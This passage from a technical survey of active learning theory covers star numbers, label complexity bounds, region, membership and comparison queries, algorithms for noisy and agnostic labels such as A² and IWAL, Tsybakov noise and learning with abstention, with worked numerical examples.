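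Straight lines in the plane also have an infinite star number. If the points lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest. The same points work in any higher dimension. Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data*, point out that this holds for any distinct points on the circle, even if they all lie within a short arc. Knowing the direction of the true line to within a degree therefore does not help in the worst case.

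The star number s is never smaller than the VC dimension, but it can be infinitely larger. Lines in the plane have a VC dimension of only 3 and an infinite star number. Hanneke and Yang prove that s is exactly the largest value the disagreement coefficient θ can take over all input distributions and true rules. On the sphere, θ was only about √d because the inputs were evenly spread.

### One positive point among n

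A large star number forces the learner to ask for many labels. Take n points, each with probability 1/n, and suppose that exactly one of them has the label 1, chosen at random. A learner asks for m labels. Until it reaches the positive point it sees only 0s, and each 0 excludes one location. It reaches the point with probability m/n. If it doesn't, it has to guess, which adds at most 1/n to its chance of success. So the learner identifies the right rule with probability at most

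(m + 1)/n.

With 1,000 points, a 95 per cent chance of success takes at least 949 labels. Any wrong answer has an error of at least 0.001, so getting the error below 0.001 with that probability also takes at least 949 labels. A passive learner needs about 3,000 labels to hit the positive point with the same probability, because random draws repeat points. Active learning reduces the number of labels by a factor of about three, and this factor stays the same as the number of points grows.

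The argument works for any set of points that meets the condition in the definition of the star number, whatever labels h₀ gives them. A class with an infinite star number has such a set of n points for every n, so in the worst case a learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels.

Hanneke and Yang prove bounds in both directions. With noiseless labels, a fixed failure probability and an infinite class of VC dimension d, the number of labels that the best learner needs in the worst case is, up to constant factors, at least

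max{min(s, 1/ε), d, log(1/ε)}

and at most

min{s, d/ε, s·d/log s} · log(1/ε).

If the star number s is finite, the number of labels needed to reach error ε grows like log(1/ε) for every input distribution, but if s is infinite, it grows like 1/ε for at least one distribution. No class has a worst-case rate in between, such as √(1/ε). A finite star number can still be too large to help in practice. For example, the class of intervals of width at least 0.002 has s ≈ 1,000, so the lower bound on the number of labels grows like 1/ε until ε is below about 0.001.

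An algorithm published by Hegedűs in 1995 and described by Wang and Dughmi shows why a finite s is enough. For any labelling of a pool, there is some set of at most s points on which at most one labelling in the class agrees with it. The learner takes a majority vote of the remaining hypotheses on every point of the pool, finds such a set for the resulting labelling, and requests the labels of its points. If all the answers match the vote, at most one labelling is left and the learner is done. If any answer contradicts the vote, it rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses. Since the class can label a pool of m points in at most about mᵈ ways, s·d·log₂(m) labels are enough. For cut-offs, the vote switches from 0 to 1 at the median of the remaining cut-offs, and the two points to query lie on either side of the switch, so the algorithm is binary search with two labels per step.

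A class with a finite star number may still leave room for a better algorithm. Black and colleagues study linear separators whose direction comes from a known list of D directions. The best-known example is decision stumps, which compare a single feature with a threshold and so have one direction per feature. Running a separate binary search along each direction takes on the order of D·log n labels for a pool of n points. Their algorithm searches along all directions at once. With a constant number of labels, it either eliminates a direction or shrinks the pool by a constant factor, so it needs on the order of D + log n labels in total, which is optimal. Ignoring constants, 100 directions and a million points would require 120 labels instead of 2,000.

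### Succeeding without knowing it

The lower bound uses a different problem for each ε, with 1,000 points for an error of 0.001 and 10,000 points for an error of 0.0001. But someone training a classifier works on a single problem. If that problem has a fixed pool of 1,000 points, 1,000 labels are enough for any ε. In *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman therefore fix the input distribution and the true rule, and study how the number of labels grows as ε shrinks.

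They also separate two ways of counting. The verifiable count is the number of labels after which the learner can output a classifier together with an upper bound ε̂ on its error, such that with probability at least 1 − δ

err(ĥ) ≤ ε̂ ≤ ε.

The true count is the number of labels the learner needs to reach err(ĥ) ≤ ε, whether or not it knows it has succeeded. For passive learning, this is often the same, up to a constant, as the number needed to verify the error. For active learning, the two can be very different. Suppose a learner of intervals answers "always 0" by default, and this is correct. Its true count is zero. But to verify the answer, it has to query a point in a constant fraction of the 1/ε stretches of length ε, since any of them could contain a small interval. After 500 evenly spaced labels of 0, it can guarantee only that its error is at most about 0.002.

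Balcan and colleagues prove that, by the true count, active learning needs fewer labels than passive learning for every class of finite VC dimension. For any passive learner and any input distribution, there is an active learner whose label count becomes a vanishing fraction of the passive one as ε goes to 0. The only exceptions are true rules that the passive learner gets exactly right after finitely many labels. The true count for active learning therefore always grows more slowly than 1/ε.

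This theorem does not specify how much more slowly than 1/ε the count grows. Dividing 1/ε by the logarithm of the logarithm of 1/ε would satisfy it, and at an error of one in a million that saves less than a factor of three. Balcan and colleagues prove much larger savings for particular problems. If the inputs are uniformly distributed, the true count grows only like a power of log(1/ε) for intervals and for linear separators that need not pass through the origin. Their method divides a hard class into easier subclasses, runs a learner on each in parallel, and compares the results. Intervals divide into those of positive width, which a search followed by binary search can find, and the rule that is always 0, which requires no labels. Balcan and colleagues also construct contrived distributions for which no learner achieves a saving of this size, even by the true count.

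For someone paying for labels, the main weakness of these results is that they don't include a stopping rule. The savings begin only after a number of labels that depends on the unknown true rule, and the buyer may not be able to tell from the labels seen so far whether that number has been reached.

Balcan and colleagues left open which classes allow exponentially fast learning in this sense. *Universal Rates for Active Learning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) answers the question for learners that decide in advance how many unlabelled inputs to draw. It studies the learning curve, the expected error after n labels, on one fixed problem at a time. The constants in a rate may depend on the problem, but one algorithm must achieve the rate on every problem. Every class then falls into one of four groups. The table gives an example of each, with intervals as an additional case.

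| Class | Star number | Worst-case labels for error ε | Active error after n labels, problem fixed | Passive error after n labels, problem fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs on whole numbers | 2 | log(1/ε) | falls as fast as one likes | e⁻ⁿ |
| Cut-offs on the real line | 2 | log(1/ε) | e⁻ⁿ | 1/n |
| Intervals | infinite | 1/ε | e⁻ⁿ | 1/n |
| Linear separators, two or more dimensions | infinite | 1/ε | faster than 1/n, but possibly only just | 1/n |
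| All possible classifiers | infinite | no guarantee | can be as slow as one likes | can be as slow as one likes |

Intervals and linear separators have the same star number but different learning curves. The difference comes from a structure that Hanneke and colleagues call an infinite star tree. The tree starts with one point whose label can flip. After that flip come two points, either of which can flip alone, then three, and so on without end. Some hypothesis must fit all the labels along every finite path. Intervals have no such tree. Once a single point has the label 1, only a cut-off on each side of it remains to be found, and that problem has a star number of 4. With linear separators, even after many labels, there can be arbitrarily large sets of points from which a separator can cut off any single point. The error of linear separators falls exponentially fast when the inputs are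 uniform, but only at a rate close to 1/n under some other distributions.

### Asking about whole regions

A learner that can ask questions like "Is there a 1 among the first 500?" can find one positive point among 1,000 with ten of them. The task is hard when the learner can only ask for labels. According to Hanneke and colleagues, a learner that may ask any yes-or-no question about its unlabelled data reaches an error of order e⁻ⁿ in every row above except the last.

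It may be impossible to ask a person arbitrary questions. In *Active Learning with Simple Questions*, Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos (2024) let the learner ask only whether all the pool points in a given region have the label y. They prove that for any class of VC dimension d, on the order of d·log n queries are enough to label a pool of n points, using regions from a family whose VC dimension is at most 6d. For lines in the plane, the learner draws two lines that divide the pool into quarters. The true boundary can't cross all four quarters, so all the points in at least one quarter have the same label, and eight queries are enough to find that quarter. Repeating this on the remaining points labels a pool of a million in fewer than 400 queries.

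But just one of those queries can cover a quarter of a million points. Kontonis and colleagues argue that spotting an exception can be much easier than labelling every point. That is plausible when the points are dots on a screen, but less plausible when they are web pages that somebody has to read.

### Composing the inputs

In membership query synthesis, the learner still asks for the label of one input at a time, but it can construct that input instead of choosing it from a pool. Wang and Dughmi show that, for linear separators in the plane, this reduces the worst-case number of labels from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε).

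Suppose again that the pool is 1,000 evenly spaced points on a circle, and the true line separates one point, labelled 1, from the rest. On a circle a thousand times larger, the side labelled 1 covers almost half of all directions, so the learner asks about points there. It soon finds a 1 and a 0, then uses two binary searches to locate the two places where the label switches. The midpoint of the arc labelled 1 lies in the same direction as the positive pool point. This takes about 25 queries instead of 949.

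Wang and Dughmi's proof covers any distribution in the plane.

1. Draw a pool large enough that a line that labels all of it correctly has error at most ε.
2. Find a centrepoint c of the pool, which is a point such that every half-plane containing c also contains at least a third of the pool. A theorem from 1946 guarantees that one exists.
3. Choose coordinates that put c at the centre of a square around the pool, and ask for the labels of the four corners. If three corners agree, everything in the triangle between them has the same label. The triangle is half the square with c on its edge, so it contains at least a third of the pool.
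4. If two corners have one label and two have the other, ask about c and the midpoints of the two sides that join differently labelled corners. Whatever the answers, points with equal labels now enclose at least a twelfth of the pool.
5. Repeat with the points that are still unsettled.

Each round uses at most seven queries and determines the labels of at least a twelfth of the remaining points, so labeling a pool of a million points takes at most about 1,100 queries.

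The proof relies on the geometry of the plane. For linear separators in d dimensions, *Point Location and Active Learning* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that needs on the order of d·log²(d)·log(d/(εδ)) queries for any distribution, close to the lower bound of d·log(1/ε). The algorithm rescales the space so that many points lie well away from the boundary, then infers the labels of a share k/d of the points from roughly k queries, where k depends on the data.

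Composing inputs doesn't help with intervals, because an interval that contains one pool point need not change the labels anywhere else on the line. So fast learning with composed queries doesn't require a finite star number, but it does require some condition that nobody has yet found. Wang and Dughmi rule out one natural candidate, the number of labels needed to convince somebody of the right answer. They construct a class in which two well-chosen labels are always enough to convince somebody, but a learner that doesn't know the answer needs on the order of 1/ε queries to find it. They conjecture that fast learning is possible exactly when a constant number of queries can always halve the number of remaining labellings of a pool.

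All these results assume that every composed input has a correct label and that somebody can supply it. Baum's *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (1991) suggested that a human expert could do so for most problems of interest. The tests in Baum and Lang's *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* used artificial functions, such as two interlocking spirals and the parity of 200 bits, for which every input has a definite label. But in 1992, Baum and Lang published *Query learning can work poorly when a human oracle is used*.

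Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) offer an explanation in *Active classification with comparison queries*. Real inputs may occupy only a thin part of the space of possible inputs, and a person may not be able to make sense of a question about an input outside it. For instance, a point halfway between pictures of a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7 is likely to be a smudge. The worked example above is more extreme, because it needs answers about inputs a thousand times further out than any real one. Kane and colleagues suggest composing inputs only close to real ones, or using a generative model to turn each query into something realistic.

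### Asking which of two points is further on the positive side

Kane and colleagues use only real inputs but add a second kind of question. They assume that the true label of x is 1 when some function f(x) is at least 0. In a label query, the learner asks whether f(x) ≥ 0, for example whether a person liked a film. In a comparison query, the learner asks whether f(a) ≥ f(b), for example which of two films the person liked more. For linear separators, f(a) − f(b) depends only on the difference a − b, so a comparison works like a label for the composed point a − b, even though the person answering sees only the real inputs a and b.

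In the plane, the procedure goes as follows. The learner draws 30 unsettled points at random and asks for their labels. With up to 30 comparisons, it then finds the positive point q closest to the boundary, and the negative point closest to the boundary. Let p and r be the corners next to q on the outline of the positive points. Every point x in the cone that starts at q and opens through p and r has the form

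x = q + α(p − q) + β(r − q), with α and β at least 0.

Since f is linear apart from a constant, f(x) = f(q) + α(f(p) − f(q)) + β(f(r) − f(q)). We know from the comparisons that neither difference is negative, so f(x) ≥ f(q) ≥ 0 and x is positive. For example, if f is 1 at q, 3 at p and 2 at r, the point with α = 2 and β = 1 has f(x) = 6. The same reasoning gives a cone of negative points. With probability at least one half, the two cones contain at least half of the remaining pool, so labeling a million points takes about 2,400 queries on average.

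The inference dimension generalizes this argument. It is the smallest number k such that, among any k points and for any f in the class, at least one point has a label that follows from the labels and comparisons of the others. It is 3 for cut-offs and 5 for lines in the plane. Without comparisons, the largest set in which no label follows from the others has size s, the star number, so the inference dimension is s + 1. Kane and colleagues prove that a class with inference dimension k needs on the order of k·log k·log n queries to settle a pool of n points, and that some pools of k points need on the order of k queries. As with the star number, there are only two cases. If k is finite, the number of queries grows like log(1/ε), and if k is infinite, the worst case is of order 1/ε.

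For linear separators in three or more dimensions, k is infinite. In the plane, comparisons help because when a line separates one point on a circle from the rest, the order of the other points' distances from the line reveals its direction. In three dimensions, n points can be placed so that a plane can separate any one of them from the rest, or leave them all on one side, with the same order of distances from the plane every time. The learner then knows the answer to every comparison in advance and must again find a single positive point using labels alone.

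Such arrangements require very finely tuned points, and Kane and colleagues show that modest restrictions exclude them. If each point can be written in B bits, on the order of B·log n queries suffice, up to smaller factors. For example, a 20-dimensional cube has about a million corners. Labeling them all takes on the order of 20² = 400 queries, ignoring constants and logarithms, whereas with labels alone it takes a million in the worst case. A margin also helps. If every point has length at most ρ and lies at least γ from the boundary, on the order of d·log(ρ/γ)·log n queries suffice, again up to smaller factors. The bound must depend on the dimension d, because n points in n + 1 dimensions can require on the order of n queries even with a wide margin.

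*The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* places weak conditions on the distribution instead of restricting the individual points. A random sample of n points may contain no point whose label follows from the rest, but under these conditions the probability of this falls roughly like 2^(−n²), with a constant in the exponent that depends on the dimension. Large sets with no such point exist, but a random sample almost never contains one.

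The guarantees of Kane and colleagues also require every comparison to be correct, even when the two points are as close as in their example, f(a) = 1.001 and f(b) = 1.0001. They mention the Bradley–Terry model as a more realistic assumption. In the form they use, the person prefers a with probability f(a)/(f(a) + f(b)), which is 50.02 per cent in this example. They leave open how to make their algorithms work with such noisy answers.

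## Noisy labels and imperfect hypothesis classes

Kane and colleagues' question about noisy answers also arises for ordinary labels, where researchers have made much more progress. CAL removes a hypothesis the first time it disagrees with a label, so one wrong label can eliminate the best hypothesis. Suppose again that the class is all cut-offs on [0,1] and that the best one is 0.3. The first input is 0.62, and the annotator mistakenly labels it 0. CAL then removes every cut-off up to 0.62, including the best. The remaining cut-offs all label everything below 0.62 as 0, so CAL never requests another label there and never receives one that would expose the mistake. It requests labels only for inputs above 0.62, receives a 1 each time, and closes in on a cut-off of 0.62, which has an error of 0.32.

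CAL needed about 16 labels on average in the noiseless version of this problem. If one label in 20 is wrong at random, there is a 56 per cent chance that at least one of the first 16 is wrong.

Correct labels can cause the same failure when the class doesn't contain the true rule. In the earlier example, the true label is 1 only between 0.3 and 0.9, so the best cut-off is still 0.3 but ν = 0.1. If CAL sees an input above 0.9 before it has seen any 1, it discards every cut-off below that input and ends with an error of at least 0.6. The first input above 0.3 determines the outcome, and it lies above 0.9 with probability 1/7. Otherwise CAL finds 0.3, but only because it sees a 1 early and so never queries the inputs above 0.9 that would have misled it.

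### Removing hypotheses by confidence bounds

In 2006, Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford published A² (for "agnostic active"), the first active learning algorithm that works without assumptions about where the errors come from. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) describes it as a robust version of CAL. A² starts with V as the whole hypothesis class and then works in rounds.

1. Draw random inputs from the disagreement region of V and ask for all their labels.
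2. For each hypothesis in V, compute a lower and an upper confidence bound on its error rate in that region.
3. Remove every hypothesis whose lower bound is above the smallest upper bound of any hypothesis in V.
4. Repeat until the disagreement region is small enough for the target error. Then label one last random sample from it and output the hypothesis in V with the lowest estimated error.

The learner can ignore points outside the disagreement region because all hypotheses in V make the same errors there. Labels from inside the region will not eliminate the best hypothesis h* from V as long as the confidence bounds hold.

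Step 3 is cautious about removing hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses and 1,000 labels, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95 per cent probability that all the true error rates are within 7.3 percentage points of the observed ones. If the best observed rate is 10 per cent, A² removes only hypotheses with an observed rate above 24.6 per cent. One wrong label changes an observed rate by 0.1 percentage points, so it hardly affects which hypotheses are removed, whereas in CAL it was enough to eliminate the best hypothesis.

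Hanneke (2011) notes in *Rates of convergence in active learning* that A² never does much worse than passive learning. How much better it does depends on the noise. For cut-offs, the number of labels grows like log(1/ε), as in binary search, provided that ε is more than 16ν. If the best cut-off is wrong on one input in 1,000 (ν = 0.001), this holds for ε above 0.016. For linear separators with inputs spread evenly on the sphere, the number of labels is of order d²·log(1/ε), provided that ε exceeds √d·ν.

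### Two fits per input

Keeping confidence bounds for every hypothesis is impractical for a large class. In 2007, Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni replaced them with two fits per input. Their algorithm keeps two lists, one of inputs whose labels it requested and one of inputs whose labels it inferred. For a new input x, it does the following.

1. Among the hypotheses that match every inferred label, find the one that gives x the label 0 and makes the fewest mistakes on the requested labels. Call it h₀. Find h₁ in the same way for the label 1.
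2. Compare the error rates of h₀ and h₁ on all the data so far. If h₀ is worse by more than a confidence margin, infer that the label is 1. If h₁ is worse by more than the margin, infer 0.
3. If neither is clearly worse, request the label.

Suppose that after 1,000 inputs the margin is 5 percentage points, h₁ has made 80 mistakes, and h₀ has made 150. Their error rates differ by 7 points, which exceeds the margin, so the algorithm infers the label 1. If h₀ had made only 110 mistakes, the gap would have been 3 points and the algorithm would have requested the label.

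An inferred label may differ from the true label, but with high probability it matches the prediction of h*, which is enough for the proof. When it does, h* has no recorded mistakes on the inferred inputs, while any hypothesis that disagrees with h* on one of them has at least one. The inferred labels can therefore only increase the number of recorded mistakes other hypotheses make relative to h*, so h* is never eliminated.

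Up to logarithmic factors, the number of labels is of order θ·d·(1 + ν²/ε²), where θ is the disagreement coefficient. When ε is smaller than ν, the leading term is

θ · d · ν²/ε².

A short calculation shows where this comes from. A passive learner needs on the order of dν/ε² random labels. The hypotheses that are hardest to tell from h* also have error rates near ν, so each differs from h* on at most about 2ν of the inputs, and the region where any of them disagrees with h* covers at most about 2θν. The active learner goes through as many inputs as the passive one but requests labels only in that region, so it needs on the order of (dν/ε²) · 2θν = 2θ·d·ν²/ε² labels. The known bound for A² has θ² in place of θ, and Hanneke presents the improvement from θ² to θ as the main advance over that bound.

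θ is at most 1/ν when computed over distances of at least ν. The leading term is therefore at most the dν/ε² of passive learning, and it is close to that when θ is close to 1/ν.

Running the algorithm as analysed is difficult for two reasons. First, finding the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard even for simple linear classes, as *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) points out. No known method is fast on every input, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Second, the theory sets the confidence margin by adding up the chances of failure over all hypotheses, which makes it far too wide. According to *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* (2021), many implementations replace the margin with a constant that the user tunes, and a good value is hard to choose before seeing a lot of data. The algorithm in that paper does without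 the constant and chooses the set of disputed inputs that best separates the remaining classifiers, taking into account how similar they are.

### What noise costs any learner

Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that every algorithm needs on the order of ν²/ε² labels in the worst case. An example with two rules shows why. The rules agree, and are right, on 80 per cent of the inputs. On the other 20 per cent, one rule always answers 0 and the other always answers 1, while the true label is 1 with probability either 0.475 or 0.525, and the learner isn't told which. The better rule has an error of 0.2 × 0.475 = 0.095 and the worse one 0.105, so the learner must pick the better rule to get within less than 0.01 of the lowest error.

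The learner can do this only by estimating the coin's bias. Being right with 95 per cent probability takes about 1,100 labels from the noisy region. In general, the size of the noisy region is proportional to ν, so the learner has to detect a bias proportional to ε/ν, which takes on the order of (ν/ε)² labels. Later proofs strengthen this lower bound to dν²/ε².

The exponential savings of binary search therefore end once ε is well below ν. Beyond that point, halving ε quadruples the number of labels, whereas a noiseless binary search would need one more label. Active learning still helps, because only one in five of a passive learner's labels comes from the noisy region, so it needs about 5,400 labels instead of 1,100.

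This argument requires labels that vary when the same input comes up again. But a problem can have deterministic labels and still be agnostic because the class lacks the true rule. If two rules differ on K inputs, the learner can find out which is better by asking about each of those inputs once, however small ε is. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) gives this upper bound of K for active learning and contrasts it with K^(1/3)/ε. It leaves the general theory of active learning with deterministic labels to future work.

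### Removing θ from the leading term

For almost twenty years, the known upper bounds had an extra factor of θ, or a similar quantity, compared with the lower bound dν²/ε². Zhang and Chaudhuri's confidence-rated method reduced this factor but did not remove it. Hanneke (2025) closed the gap in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, which gives an algorithm whose leading term has no such factor for any class and proves that this term is optimal. The leading term is of order dν²/ε², smaller than the passive term of order dν/ε² by a factor proportional to ν.

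The table gives both terms for d = 10 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Best-in-class error ν | Passive, dν/ε² | Active, dν²/ε² | Passive divided by active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 30,000 | 9,000 | 3.3 |

The noisier the problem, the less choosing the labels helps. The saving is a factor of 1/ν, which doesn't grow as ε shrinks.

A small change to the two-rule example shows how the factor θ can come from wasted labels. The noiseless 80 per cent now consists of 800 inputs, each with probability 0.001 and label 0. h* predicts 0 everywhere, and it has 800 rivals, each of which predicts 1 on the whole noisy region and on a different one of the 800 inputs. Each rival differs from h* on only 20.1 per cent of the inputs, but every input has at least one rival that disagrees with h* there, so θ is about 5. As long as the learner doesn't know the bias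 of the coin, it cannot exclude any of the rivals, because a mistake on one input in 1,000 is too small to determine which rule has the lower error. A learner that queries any input on which the remaining rules disagree therefore uses only a fifth of its labels in the noisy region and needs about 5,400 in total, like a passive learner. If it used nearly all its labels in the noisy region, it would need about 1,100, plus those required to find the region. An algorithm that reaches dν²/ε² for every class has to avoid this waste.

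Hanneke's theorem is about the leading term, which dominates when ε is small compared with ν. The agnostic bound must also contain a lower-order term for some classes, because a noiseless problem is also an agnostic problem, and searching for one positive point among many takes on the order of min{s, 1/ε} labels in the worst case, where s is the star number. For a class with an infinite star number, this is 100 labels when ε = 0.01. If ν is also 0.01, the leading term dν²/ε² is only 10 in the setting of the table, so it is a poor guide to the total. The leading term exceeds 1/ε only when ν is above √(ε/d), here about 0.03. The theorem is therefore most informative for problems with a fair amount of noise, where the saving is a moderate factor.

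### Competing with the best learner for one problem

A bound for the worst problem in a class may be too pessimistic for the problem at hand. Price and Zhou (2023) instead compare their algorithm with the best possible one for the same hypothesis class and input distribution. If some algorithm can reach an error of order ν with m* queries, theirs does so with on the order of m*·log N queries, where N is the number of hypotheses. Their algorithm gives each hypothesis a weight and lowers the weight of those that disagree with a label, so a good hypothesis can recover from a few bad labels. As in generalized binary search, it looks for queries that divide the weight well.

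For a million hypotheses, the natural logarithm of N is about 14. Price and Zhou also prove that doing better than this logarithmic overhead is NP-hard in general, so any algorithm that did would probably take far too long to run.

The guarantee avoids the ν²/ε² term by allowing more error, up to a constant times ν instead of ν plus a small ε. This is useful when ν is tiny. But when ν = 0.1, a constant of 5 would allow an error of 0.5, which a learner can reach by guessing.

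### Training on labels that a learner chose

The labels an active learner collects are not a random sample. If people reuse them, perhaps to train a different kind of model, the new model may do well on those labels but badly on ordinary inputs.

Suppose that 90 per cent of inputs are of type A and 10 per cent are of type B. The learner requests labels for every B but only one in ten As. Rule g mislabels 20 per cent of the As and no Bs, while rule h mislabels 90 per cent of the Bs and no As. Over all inputs, g has an error rate of 18 per cent and h has an error rate of 9 per cent. But the collected labels contain ten Bs for every nine As, so g is wrong on about 9 per cent of them and h on about 47 per cent. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest errors on the collected labels as they stand will therefore choose g, even though its error rate over all inputs is twice that of h.

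Importance weighting corrects this. If the learner asks about an input with probability p, each label it gets counts 1/p times. Here each A counts ten times and each B once, and the estimated error rates go back to 18 and 9 per cent, apart from chance variation. The correction works in general because an input with loss ℓ adds ℓ/p to the total with probability p and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds

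p · (ℓ/p) + (1 − p) · 0 = ℓ.

Importance weighting requires every input to have a probability p above zero of being queried. CAL never queries an input on which the whole version space agrees, so these inputs have no labels to weight. The method of Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni fills in these labels with the predictions of h*, so a richer model trained on them would also learn the mistakes of h*. A very small p is also a problem, because a label queried with p = 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000, and a single unusual label can then change the result.

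In 2009, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford introduced importance-weighted active learning (IWAL), which requests each input's label with probability p. It sets p to the largest difference between the losses of any two remaining hypotheses on that input, over all possible labels. Suppose the loss is squared error and the remaining hypotheses predict values between 0.4 and 0.5 for some input. Their losses lie between 0.25 and 0.36 if the label is 1, and between 0.16 and 0.25 if it is 0. The largest difference is 0.11, so the learner requests the label with probability 0.11 and, if it does, counts it about nine times. IWAL never needs many more labels than ordinary supervised learning, and its analysis extends θ to losses other than the number of mistakes. When the loss is the number of mistakes, p is always 0 or 1, and the learner requests labels exactly where the remaining hypotheses disagree.

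In 2010, Beygelzimer, Hsu, Langford and Zhang introduced an algorithm that does not keep a version space. For each new input, it finds the hypothesis with the lowest weighted error so far, and the best one among those that give the input the other label. If their error rates are close, it queries the label. If the gap G between the rates is large, it queries with a probability of roughly log(t)/(t·G²) after t inputs. With t = 10,000, and ignoring constants, a gap of 0.1 gives a probability of about 9 per cent and a gap of 0.3 about one per cent. The probability never reaches zero, so every input has some chance of being labelled. Because no hypothesis is permanently removed, the algorithm is easier to run with the approximate training methods used in practice. Users also run it with a tuned constant in place of the theoretical margin.

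### Noise that is worst near the boundary

The lower bound of ν²/ε² comes from a large region where every label is close to a coin flip. Often the doubtful inputs are mostly those near the boundary between the labels. Tsybakov noise describes this case. Let q(x) be the probability that input x gets the label 1. The condition says that, for some constant c, some α between 0 and 1, and every t > 0,

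P( |q(x) − 1/2| ≤ t ) ≤ c · t^(α/(1 − α)).

The class must also contain the best possible rule, which predicts 1 exactly where q(x) is at least one half. Many inputs may have q(x) close to one half when α is near 0, but as α approaches 1, almost none do.

Suppose inputs are evenly spread over [0,1] and q(x) = x, so the best cut-off is 0.5. The share of inputs with q within t of one half is 2t, so the exponent is 1 and α = 1/2. Placing the cut-off at 0.6 adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the error, because labels between 0.5 and 0.6 are nearly random. To tell that 0.6 is too high, the learner must find out which label is more common 0.1 from the boundary, where the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. That takes on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 labels if the learner can choose which inputs to label. A passive learner gets a label close enough to the boundary only about one time in ten, so it needs on the order of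 1,000. If ε is the added error, these numbers are 1/ε and 1/ε^1.5.

Hanneke and Yang found the worst-case rates for every α. Passive learning needs on the order of d/ε^(2−α) labels. For α up to 1/2, active learning needs on the order of d/ε^(2−2α), whatever the star number. For α above 1/2, this rate still holds when the star number is finite, but the rate becomes 1/ε when the star number is infinite. The table shows the power of 1/ε at ε = 0.01, without the factors that depend on d, s and the noise constant.

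| α | Passive | Active, finite star number | Active, infinite star number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 250 | 6 | 100 |

Active learning has the better rate in every row. With many near-ties, the advantage is small, and it is the same for easy and hard classes because the noise accounts for most of the labels. With few near-ties, the advantage depends on the structure of the class, as it does without noise. In the limiting case α = 1, also called Massart noise, q(x) differs from one half by at least a fixed amount for every input. If the star number is also finite, the number of labels needed is again a power of log(1/ε).

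### Letting the learner abstain

Much of the difficulty caused by noise comes from inputs where even the best answer is little better than a guess. A learner that may abstain doesn't have to work out the best answer for them. In the usual set-up, due to Chow, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of 1/2 − γ, slightly less than the expected loss of a coin flip. The learner's average loss must be at most ε above the error of the best hypothesis, which has to answer every time.

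Zhu explains the effect with a problem that has only one input. If the input's label is 1 with probability 0.505, a learner that cannot abstain needs about 27,000 labels to identify 1 as the more common label with 95 per cent reliability. If the probability is 0.5005, it needs about 2.7 million. Now suppose the learner can abstain for a loss of 0.4, so that γ = 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 labels give it an estimate within 0.05 of the true probability, with the same reliability. If the estimate is more than 0.05 away from one half, the majority label is certain, and the learner gives it. Otherwise the true probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so either answer would be wrong at least 40 per cent of the time, and abstaining is no worse. So 740 labels are enough, however small ε is.

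Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy proved in 2021 that abstention makes exponential savings possible in general, without any condition on the noise. Their algorithm maintains a version space and repeatedly looks for the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes, so it runs into the same computational obstacle as the method of Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* avoids this by working with regression functions, which predict the probability q(x) instead of a label. Fitting such functions by least squares is easy for many classes. The learner keeps the functions that fit the labels well so far, and for each new input computes the lowest and highest probability that any of them predicts. With γ = 0.1, it would treat three inputs like this:

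| Range of predicted probabilities | What the learner does |
|---|---|
| 0.62 to 0.80 | answers 1, asks for no label |
| 0.45 to 0.58 | abstains, asks for no label |
| 0.35 to 0.70 | asks for the label |

CAL would also query the second input, and might keep querying similar inputs indefinitely. Zhu describes the new algorithm as the first computationally efficient one with exponential label savings and no low-noise condition. Its label bound uses a disagreement coefficient for predicted values instead of labels, a measure researchers had developed for contextual bandits.

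The number of labels saved depends on the penalty for abstaining. In the one-input problem the number of labels needed grows as 1/γ², so raising the penalty from 0.4 to 0.49 increases it from 740 to about 74,000. The guarantee's usefulness also depends on whether someone else can handle the inputs on which the learner abstains. When Massart or Tsybakov noise does hold, Zhu shows that a modified version gives a classifier with the best possible rate under the ordinary error measure, which has no reduced penalty for abstaining.

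### When the regression model is wrong

The regression approach again assumes a form of realizability. It allows any noise, but one of the regression functions must predict the true probability for every input. If none does, the learner can treat a wrong answer as settled, even when its class contains a function that would classify every input correctly.

Suppose there are three inputs, 0, 1 and 10, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The label of 0 is always 0, and the labels of 1 and 10 are always 1. The regression functions are straight lines, and the learner predicts 1 where the line is above one half. Many lines classify all three inputs correctly. But the line with the smallest squared error has to pass near the distant point at 10, and its values are 0.38 at 0, 0.47 at 1 and 1.21 at 10. It therefore misclassifies the input 1, which gives an error rate of 40 per cent. Labelling more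 randomly drawn inputs makes this worse, because the lines that fit well all move closer to the best-fitting one. The range of their predictions at 1 shrinks towards 0.47 until it no longer includes one half, and the learner stops requesting labels.

Ganju and colleagues, in *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025), replace the assumption that the set of regression functions contains the true probabilities with a considerably weaker condition. They also require the set to be convex, meaning that the average of any two functions in it is also in it. They get label counts comparable to those of earlier work and show that the earlier algorithms can fail under the same weaker condition. In each round, their algorithm fits a new function from the whole class to the labels requested in that round. The final classifier combines the functions from all the rounds.

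In the example with three inputs, refitting can repair the mistake. If an early round settles inputs 0 and 10 but leaves input 1 in doubt, the next round collects labels only at input 1. Those labels are all 1, so a line that fits them gives the right answer there. But if the first round collects so many labels that the range at input 1 also excludes one half, the learner keeps the wrong answer. A guarantee for misspecified models therefore still needs a condition on how the model is wrong, and a learner can't easily check that condition from the labels it has chosen to collect.

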